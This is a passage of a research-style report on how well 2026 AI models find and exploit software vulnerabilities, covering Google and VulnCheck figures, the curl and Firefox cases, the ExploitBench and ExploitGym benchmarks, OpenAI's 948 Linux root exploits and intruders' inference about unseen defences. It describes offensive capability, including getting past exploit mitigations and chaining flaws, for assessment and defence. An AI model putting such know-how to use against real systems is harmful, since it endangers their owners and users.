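Glasswing's figures come from a single developer and its partners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, takes a broader view. It uses public records from January 2025 to August 2026 to compare vulnerabilities that AI probably discovered with the rest.

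| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on somebody else's computer over a network, is among the worst things a vulnerability can allow. The risk levels are Google's own and differ from the severity scores in the public catalogue. Markovic (2026) puts the contrast in the headline, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. But the figures for high-risk flaws are almost the same for both groups, as Antipov (2026) also reports in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*. The groups differ in how many flaws are medium rather than low risk.

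In *Google* (Greig, 2026), the analyst Kelli Vanderlee explains that a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security, can be exploited reliably and on a wide scale, and presents no major obstacle to attackers. AI had found some of these, including a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let a stranger run commands without logging in. An agent from Hacktron AI discovered that flaw by itself. But flaws found by AI were only slightly more likely than others to be high-risk.

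Even the difference at medium risk may have little to do with the models' abilities. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's view that the difference probably reflects, in large part, where agents are pointed. Researchers tend to aim them at critical infrastructure, such as the software that keeps cloud customers separate, instead of scanning everything. Flaws in such code tend to be serious whoever finds them. Testing whether AI finds worse flaws than people do would require comparing people and agents searching the same programs.

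The count is incomplete. CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery, so Google could only identify cases where the records gave some indication of it. Markovic adds that cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE entry. If the uncounted flaws differ from the counted ones, the percentages in the table could be too high or too low.

The 50% is a share of the flaws that AI found, not of all vulnerabilities. AI's share of all vulnerabilities is much smaller on the public evidence. In a separate count, VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, according to The Next Web. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,477 in July. If the months between fell in that range, the half-year total was between 30,000 and 63,000, and the AI-assisted discoveries would be roughly 2%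 to 4% of it. That estimate is a minimum, because many AI discoveries go unlabelled.

The number of disclosures doubled between January and August, to 10,740 a month. AI probably accounts for some of the increase, but the figures also depend on how freely projects assign catalogue numbers. Antipov notes that about 5,000 of the year's entries mention the Linux kernel, and that some open-source projects now assign numbers automatically. Submissions to the main US vulnerability database had already more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, mostly before models could find vulnerabilities.

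### A better model or a bigger budget?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, tried to work out how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded each month at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

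The timing fits the launch of Glasswing on 7 April, but a simple formula shows why that isn't enough. If $S$ is the amount spent on searching and $r$ is the number of vulnerabilities found per dollar, the number found is

$$V = r \times S$$

A better model raises $r$, but the May figure would have been the same if $r$ had stayed constant and these organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching. Spending did rise. Anthropic offered Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was paying for searches through its Daybreak programme. Nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent before and after, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from more spending.

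The April figure is also doubtful because organisations usually record a vulnerability some time after they find it. Part of April's increase probably came from searches that began before most partners had the model, and earlier models or ordinary audits may have found some of those flaws. The same delay means that the May figure may leave out much of what Mythos Preview had already found.

Anthropic compared several models using the same number of runs for each. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes in the mildest category and about 100 in the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 across those two categories, more than twice as many as either.

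This is the best evidence that the model itself improved, though it doesn't account for cost. IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so a user with a fixed budget could give the older model several tries at each entry point. Some of the extra tries would produce the same crashes again, so it is unclear which model would do better on the same budget. The test also measures how severe a crash a model can cause, which combines finding a flaw with exploiting it.

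The partners' impressions are mixed too. Amazon's cloud division told Epoch AI's readers little more than that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it strengthen some of its best-tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but that figure covered OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched.

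In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also found it suspicious that maintainers had fixed almost none of the reported flaws. The share with a fix has since risen from 6% in May to 12% in November, but it is still low.

Epoch AI's conclusion falls between the two positions. It considers Mythos Preview very capable at discovery, perhaps comparable to an elite human researcher, but thinks earlier models were already very good. It sees clearer gains in fewer false positives and better judgements of severity, which matter because somebody has to read every report.

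#### Recognising a flaw and finding it

Epoch AI bases part of its case for the earlier models on findings from AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. AISLE reports that even some small open models, which anyone can download, recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If small models can do the same job, Anthropic's model is less special than it looks, and restricting access to it achieves less.

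But recognising a flaw in code that somebody has selected is an easier job than finding it in a whole program. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a flaw. A small model spots the flaw 90% of the time when it sees that function, and wrongly raises the alarm on 2% of the sound ones. Shown only the flawed function, it looks excellent. Let loose on the whole program, it raises about 200 false alarms, and the chance that any particular alarm is real is

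$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.02 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.4\%$$

Whether this matters depends on who has to check the alarms. An agent can test each suspected memory error by trying to cause a crash, so the 200 false alarms use only computing time, and a weak model with a good scaffold might find real zero-days. If the flaw is a logic error, a person may have to check every alarm and will soon stop reading them.

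Selecting the relevant code for a model can also reveal part of the answer. In the OpenBSD case, showing a model only the relevant lines indicates that the missing check, the list update and the comparison are related. Mythos Preview had to find that connection in a much larger amount of code.

However, Anthropic's scaffold also did some of the selecting, by ranking the files and pointing each agent at one of them. Software can therefore do part of this work, and a small model may not need a person to choose the code for it. AISLE's result is good evidence that the knowledge needed to understand these flaws is widespread among models. To show that small models can also find the flaws, someone would have to give them whole programs, with the same scaffold and budget as a leading model, and count the new flaws that maintainers confirm.

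## Which unknown vulnerabilities do they miss?

Agents seem to do worst on flaws that take many steps to reach within an application, flaws in rarely used code, and flaws that software cannot confirm automatically. The evidence comes from a few tests and from curl and Firefox, two heavily searched programs in which later searches found flaws that earlier ones had missed. Nobody knows what share of flaws agents miss in real software.

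### Why misses are hard to count

The share of flaws that a search misses is

$$1 - \frac{\text{flaws found}}{\text{flaws present}}$$

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so although maintainers can confirm how many a tool found, researchers can't tell how many it missed. They can get round this by testing a model on old flaws whose locations they know, but the model may remember those flaws from its training.

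By the middle of 2026, the public tests were also mostly saturated, meaning that the best models scored close to the maximum. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test, which also measures exploitation. In CyberGym, a public collection of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, the model gets a description of each flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, so most of the searching is already done.

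Another approach is to compare two separate searches of the same code. The developers of CyberGym also gave agents the latest code of 431 open-source projects, this time without descriptions. An agent running GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and one running GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. So GPT-5 found 4 of the 7 flaws that GPT-4.1 had shown to exist, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, the total would be

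$$N \approx \frac{7 \times 22}{4} \approx 39$$

The two agents found 25 different flaws between them, and the overlap in their findings suggests that both missed about 14 more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low here, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Some are much easier to find than others, so two models will tend to find the same ones.

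### A test with a known number of flaws

*AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a benchmark by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), gives an idea of how much too low. It contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were already public and 18 were zero-days that the researchers had first reported to the developers. They planted the other 36 behind ordinary-looking pages to test whether agents would explore.

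The agents saw only the running website, as an outside attacker would, so the benchmark doesn't fill the gap Epoch AI described for source code. Each run covered one application and lasted at most 150 steps or two hours. A checking program gave credit only if the agent's exploit had the required effect at the right address. The researchers ran six systems three times each, at three levels of help. The table shows the average share of the 110 vulnerabilities that each system exploited in a run.

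| Model | No hints | Told which pages are vulnerable | Also told the type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

GPT-5.5's score doubled when it was told where to look, and hardly changed further when it was also told what kind of flaw to look for. On its own, it found only about half of the flaws it could exploit. Liu and colleagues traced most failures to poor exploration, with agents staying on the obvious pages and never reaching the vulnerable ones. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Ordinary web scanners have had the same difficulty for years.

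Even with both hints, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the flaws, so choosing where to look can't be the whole problem. The budget may explain some of these failures. One application contained 16 of the flaws, which left an agent about nine steps for each. The models also date from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

The results varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws over its three runs, and the published totals imply that only five of them turned up every time. On average, a run found about 18 flaws and any two runs had nine in common. The fish-counting method would therefore estimate a total of about $18 \times 18 / 9 = 36$, but the applications contained at least 110. The estimate is too low because most of the flaws were so far beyond the agent's ability that they didn't affect the overlap between runs. Someone who kept running the same agent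 on their own program would see fewer and fewer new flaws, and might wrongly conclude that few remained.

The real total was higher than 110, because the agents also found vulnerabilities that were not on the list. Some were public flaws that the researchers had left out, but others were zero-days. In ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, GPT-5.5 found a flaw that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps take control of the service. The researchers checked the extra finds by hand and did not include them in the scores. The scores combine public, unknown and planted flaws, so we can't tell from them whether the unknown ones were harder to find.

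### What later searches found in curl

The data-transfer program curl is a harder target than most. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the months before Anthropic's model searched curl. A dozen or more of those bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.

In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of those were real.

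Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that the model was significantly better at finding flaws than earlier tools. There may simply have been few flaws left to find. Stenberg partly accepts this explanation, since the first tools had more and easier bugs to choose from. Epoch AI goes further and suggests that earlier AI tools had found all the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

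Later searches suggest that more than a few flaws were left. The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any release before it. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort found them following the Mythos scan. One had been in the code since March 2001. It let curl's library keep using an open connection after a program switched to a different client certificate, which could let someone bypass a login. curl's notice *CVE-2026-18924* describes another old flaw, present in every version from 7.44.0 up to and including the June release. Both flaws were in the code that Mythos Preview read in May.

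In late May the project expected to have published 30 vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June. Stenberg reports that it had confirmed 81 by November. Developers may have introduced some of these after the scan, but very likely not most of them.

Anthropic later set up OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. In September it found a vulnerability that Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls one of the worst in curl in a long time. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, but the conditions were so hard to meet that a crash was more likely. This was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, so AI searches had not stopped finding serious flaws either.

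The May scan is therefore poor evidence about both the model and the code. It was a single scan that somebody else set up, and Stenberg suspects that it had a high certainty threshold for reporting flaws, which would produce few false alarms but miss more flaws.

The security start-up AISLE, whose tool found the 25-year-old flaw and five others that year, told SecurityWeek that the easy bugs in curl are gone and the rest are in places such as old protocols, the reuse of connections and code that people forget about. Another flaw from the June release fits this description. Websites may not set cookies for a whole shared domain such as co.uk, but a single dot at the end of the website's name defeated curl's check for this. Each part of the program handled the dot reasonably, and the flaw appeared only when the parts worked together.

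### What later searches found in Firefox

AI tools have also searched Firefox several times. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of the browser's files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that this led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Opus 4.6 had probably missed most of them, though the two searches may have had very different budgets.

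Mozilla considers Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and says it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. Mozilla is well placed to judge because it has studied such researchers' work for years. But its judgement is based on the flaws that the model reported. A model could write reports as good as an expert's and still miss flaws that the expert would have caught. To find out, someone would have to give both the same code and compare what each missed.

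Mozilla also writes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. The first claim is true of any fixed piece of software. In November 2026, however, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some may be in code that Mozilla added after the spring, but if many are older, the Mythos search missed them.

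The number of published vulnerabilities doesn't show how close Mozilla is to finding them all. Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single catalogue number, but now publishes a separate notice for each, which raises the count even if its staff find no more errors. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

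### How filtering out false alarms adds misses

A search can also lose a flaw that the model noticed, if the checks that remove false alarms also remove the report. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 functions, 10 contain a vulnerability. A model that flags 80% of the flawed functions and 1% of the sound ones produces 8 real reports and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of its reports are real.

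Now suppose that software tries to reproduce every reported flaw, which removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real reports. About 5 false reports and 7 real ones remain, so 7 of 12 are real.

Maintainers would rather read 12 reports than 108, but with filtering the search misses about three of the ten flaws instead of two. That trade-off is usually worthwhile, because unfiltered reports can be useless in practice. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* points out that a wrong report takes almost no effort to generate but takes a maintainer a long time to disprove. Mozilla's early experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false positives to be useful on a large scale. According to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, this changed when agents could run code and discard any suspected bug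 they could not reproduce.

The filter works better for some flaws than for others. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that it is extremely reliable when there is a clearly defined condition for success, and that memory errors are especially easy to check. Many logic errors have no such condition, because software can't determine what the developers intended. The people running a search then have to read those reports themselves, discard them or leave logic errors out of the search. Logic errors therefore probably make up a larger share of the flaws that agents miss than of those they find.

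A reproducible bug may not be a vulnerability. In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, with material for reproducing them. Stenberg and the other maintainers found that 41 described real problems but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs, often involving combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Three reports did not describe bugs, and one had the issue backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

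Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly because they were overwhelmed with reports. Under the old rules, the same scan might have scored better than five out of 45. The number of vulnerabilities a tool is counted as finding or missing therefore depends partly on the maintainers' standards.

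### New classes of vulnerability

Agents might also be missing whole classes of vulnerability that nobody has thought of yet. Mozilla has seen no sign of any. Every bug that the models found in Firefox could also have been found by an elite human researcher, and Mozilla doubts that future models will discover forms of vulnerability that people can't understand. It reasons that developers build programs like Firefox from separate modules so that people can work out whether each one is correct, and that this limits how complex a flaw can be. But it warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and their bugs may become more complicated too.

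This is an argument against incomprehensible flaws, but a new class of flaw can be easy to understand. Server-side request forgery was once a new class, and it takes one sentence to explain. Firefox's design doesn't rule out another class that simple.

The usual methods of checking would also be unlikely to recognise a new class of vulnerability if an agent found one. AgentCyberRange's checking program could give credit only for effects that the researchers had defined in advance, and a tool that detects memory errors can't detect other flaws. An automatic filter might reject a new kind of flaw as a false alarm. Human reviewers are more flexible, and those at Mozilla and curl have read hundreds of AI-assisted findings without reporting a new class. New classes are therefore probably rare among the flaws that agents report, but most of these searches were for kinds of flaw that somebody already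 knew how to check.

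## Can they turn a vulnerability into a working attack despite standard protections?

The strongest models can turn some vulnerabilities into working attacks despite standard protections, even in web browsers, which are among the best-protected programs. In the main controlled test, from May 2026, standard protections still stopped most of the best models' exploits. By October, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced 948 working exploits for Linux in a single run.

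Most memory errors first show up as a crash. To exploit one, an attacker has to control the error so that the program does something specific rather than stop. A model can find many flaws by reading code, but exploiting one takes a precise understanding of the program as it runs, often over many steps that all have to work. Exploit mitigations are meant to make those steps fail. Their designers assume that some flaws will always remain, and try to limit the harm from each to a crash. Some mitigations hide where a program keeps things in memory, and others isolate parts of the program so that damage can't spread. Unlike an owner's private detection rules, these designs are public, so models could have studied them in training.

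A model can be good at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, found vulnerabilities in open-source projects at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but was well behind at writing exploits. Anthropic notes in the system card, its published account of the model's tests, that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for such tasks. The lack of specific training can't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for them either. Exploitation may require greater general ability than discovery.

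### Anthropic's Firefox comparison

The biggest improvement came between February and April 2026. Anthropic had two of its models write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Each model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 crashes. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times (72%) and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

The models attacked this part of Firefox on its own, without the sandbox that normally surrounds it, so the test doesn't show whether they could have taken over the whole browser. All the attempts started from the same 50 crashes, so the 181 successes don't represent 181 separate exploitable flaws.

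### ExploitBench

Two academic benchmarks from May 2026 test exploitation separately from discovery by giving the model a known vulnerability. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. All of V8's normal protections were left on, including a sandbox that isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these vulnerabilities.

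The agent receives the vulnerable program, a short description and the fix, which shows where the flaw is. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. It is scored on how far it gets up a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program verifies each step. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each vulnerability and counted every capability it showed in any run. For four of the models, the table shows the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

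| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

With pass-or-fail scoring, the last three models would all have scored zero. On the ladder, they often gained some control but almost never escaped the sandbox. They often got stuck with plenty of turns left, so more turns would probably not have helped much. A different scaffold helped a little, as GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex managed to run the attacker's code for one vulnerability.

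Mythos Preview was fairly reliable, typically succeeding in two of the three runs on each vulnerability that it exploited at all. A run cost $204 on average, so three runs at each of the 41 vulnerabilities cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 that it exploited. In a second set of runs, the software also reminded models to keep going or to wrap up. Across both sets, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

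These flaws were public, so the model may have remembered some of the exploits, but at least one success is hard to explain that way. The known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee says no public information about it was available.

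Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which the models could not have memorised the exploits. It used 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, and all 12 exploits came to light after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money. But smart contracts don't have the protections that browsers and operating systems have, so the result is evidence that the model can exploit new flaws, not that it can get past those protections.

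### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software. It has 898 vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has one try of up to two hours, with the standard protections off. To pass, it must use the intended flaw to run code that it should not be able to run.

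The researchers then turned the protections on and had each model retry the vulnerabilities it had exploited.

| Model | Exploited with protections off | Exploited again with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

The protections seem to have stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. These figures probably overstate the protections' effect, because agents don't repeat every success even when nothing has changed. If Mythos Preview repeated two thirds of its successes, as it typically did in ExploitBench, it would have exploited about 105 of the 157 vulnerabilities again with the protections still off. Measured against those 105, its 45 successes with protections on would mean that the protections stopped about 57% of its exploits. A second unprotected run would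 have shown how many successes it actually repeats. Wang and colleagues also didn't retry the vulnerabilities that a model had failed on the first time, so the totals with protections on may be slightly too low.

In one case, the protections were clearly a bigger obstacle than the novelty of the flaw. GPT-5.4 received a V8 flaw reported after the model's training data ended, along with an input that crashed only a special test version of the program. The model still turned it into a working exploit for the normal version, but it failed when the protections were on.

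Even the unprotected scores look low, at 17% for Mythos Preview and 13% for GPT-5.5. One reason is that some of the 898 flaws can't give an attacker control. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws can do so when the protections are off. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Some other models stopped early because they assessed the flaw as unusable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 times to write an exploit.

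The scoring also leaves out some attacks that worked. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through a flaw other than the intended one, and GPT-5.5 into another 90. Usually the model had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. An intruder can use any flaw that works, so the totals including these attacks (226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5) are more relevant for measuring danger than the scored 157 and 120.

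### What the two designs can show

V8 appears in both benchmarks, so comparing its results gives an idea of how much benchmark design affects the score. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44%), but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench used flaws that were known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, showed the model the fix and gave it three tries. ExploitGym included many flaws that may be useless to an attacker, withheld the fix and allowed one try. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance that a model could exploit the next flaw found in V8.

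ExploitGym is better for estimating how much protections help, because it compares results on the same flaws with and without them. ExploitBench is better for judging how close the models are to succeeding, because it records partial progress. For example, GPT-5.5 gained some control on 13 V8 flaws. ExploitGym would have counted these attempts as failures, but they suggest that a somewhat better model could get much further.

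Neither benchmark covers a complete attack on a browser. Cheng and colleagues liken full control of V8 to control of one browser tab, and an attacker would have to get past more protections to control the rest of the computer. But both benchmarks supply one flaw at a time, while a real attacker can combine several. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could chain minor flaws into a serious exploit.

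### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and fitted a straight line to models' progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line predicts for a model released seven months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

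These figures help explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was hardly any better than GPT-5.5. Others had used older benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI concludes that the released version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but a single index doesn't show how results differ between targets. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With protections on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview exploited 3.

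A seven-month lead counted from April ends in November 2026, and newer models have already appeared. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, from June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* gives Mythos 5's ExploitBench score as 78%. This figure may be the average share of the 16 capabilities that the model reached, so it can't be compared directly with 18 vulnerabilities out of 41.

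In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 in its security tests, and did substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at discovering vulnerabilities. As Opus 5 showed, that doesn't necessarily mean it has improved as much at exploiting them.

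OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its scale for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This claim is broader than either benchmark could support, since both start from a known flaw.

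Most users don't get these abilities in full. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the developers' filters off. When they turned on OpenAI's standard filters and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

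### OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits

In November 2026 OpenAI described a much larger exercise that used an upcoming security model to search the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) lists the stages. Agents looked for possible flaws, tried to reproduce each one on an isolated machine and write an exploit for it, and then wrote a fix. Security researchers review the results before OpenAI reports them to the maintainers.

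The agents identified 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours. For 948 of those (55%), they produced an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux account full administrator rights. They also wrote 291 exploits that leak information. The target was a commonly used version of Linux, which would normally have standard protections turned on.

This result is striking next to ExploitGym, where the best model in May exploited only 11% of the kernel flaws, even without protections. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's agents searched the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, where a flaw is most useful for gaining administrator rights, and the run had a large budget. But the choice of flaws could hardly explain 948 working exploits if models were still as weak at exploiting the kernel as they were in the spring.

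OpenAI also believes that the agents discovered and used at least ten new techniques for exploiting Linux. If so, they went further than the agents in Heelan's QuickJS experiment, which combined gaps that human exploit writers already use.

The run cost $1,213,430 in OpenAI API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploits. This excludes the cost of training the model, building the system and reviewing the results. If a researcher spent four hours on each exploit and its fix, the review alone would take almost 3,800 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

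An attacker could spend less by skipping the fixes and the careful review and stopping after the first exploit that worked. But they would need a model this capable without its safeguards, and an account on the target machine before any of the 948 exploits became useful. The $1,280 doesn't include the cost of getting that account.

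## What happens when they meet a defence they know nothing about?

In the hardest public test so far, two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run that finished. The models had never seen the network before, but nobody was watching it for intruders. There seems to be no published test of a leading model against defenders who notice an attack and respond, so the effect of unfamiliar defences is still largely unmeasured in the case that matters most.

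### What makes a control unfamiliar

Few controls are completely unknown, because companies mostly buy their security software. The unfamiliar part is what each owner did with it afterwards.

A security team might write a private detection rule that raises an alarm whenever anyone except two named employees accesses the backup server at night. This is an ordinary kind of rule, but an outsider doesn't know that it exists or whom it exempts. An outsider also doesn't know the local configuration, such as which accounts can log in to which machines.

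Some of a business's rules exist outside its computers. For example, a finance department may insist on a phone call before it changes a supplier's bank details. An intruder with full control of the payment program would still have to get past that check.

Defenders who respond to an attack are the least familiar defence, because they change the system while the attack is under way. Once they spot an intruder, they can reset passwords or disconnect a machine, so what the intruder learned an hour earlier may no longer be true.

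These controls also differ in how much of them an intruder can see. Someone who is already inside can often read the local configuration, and a model that can inspect a control soon learns how it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud platform. It found and fixed several real problems, even though the configuration was presumably in no model's training data. However, AISI gave the models access, which an intruder would have to gain first.

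### Learning without feedback

A tool can't remember details that its model never saw, so it has to work out an unfamiliar control from the target's replies.

Suppose a payment system has a secret limit somewhere between £1 and £1,000, in whole pounds. If it openly refuses payments above the limit, an attacker can halve the range of possible values with each try. Ten tries are enough to find the limit, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Now suppose the system accepts every payment and quietly sends the large ones to a clerk. Every try looks the same from outside, so even a thousand tries would reveal nothing about the limit.

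Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general version. Let $D$ mean that the defenders have noticed the intruder, and let $R$ be the reply that the intruder gets from the system. Then

$$P(D \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(R \mid D)\,P(D) + P(R \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

If the reply is equally likely whether or not the defenders have noticed, the right-hand side reduces to $P(D)$, and the intruder learns nothing from the reply about whether they have noticed, however capable the model is.

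The intruder gets some feedback if the defenders eventually remove it, but that feedback comes late and is hard to use. If the intruder has taken twenty steps by then, any of them could have raised the alarm.

A silent control, such as a private detection rule, doesn't block anything, so it helps only if a person or program responds to the alarm before the intruder has finished. Most tests of attack tools have left out that response.

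### AISI's undefended ranges

AISI's first widely reported cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first survey to a full takeover. The intruder starts with a way into the network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

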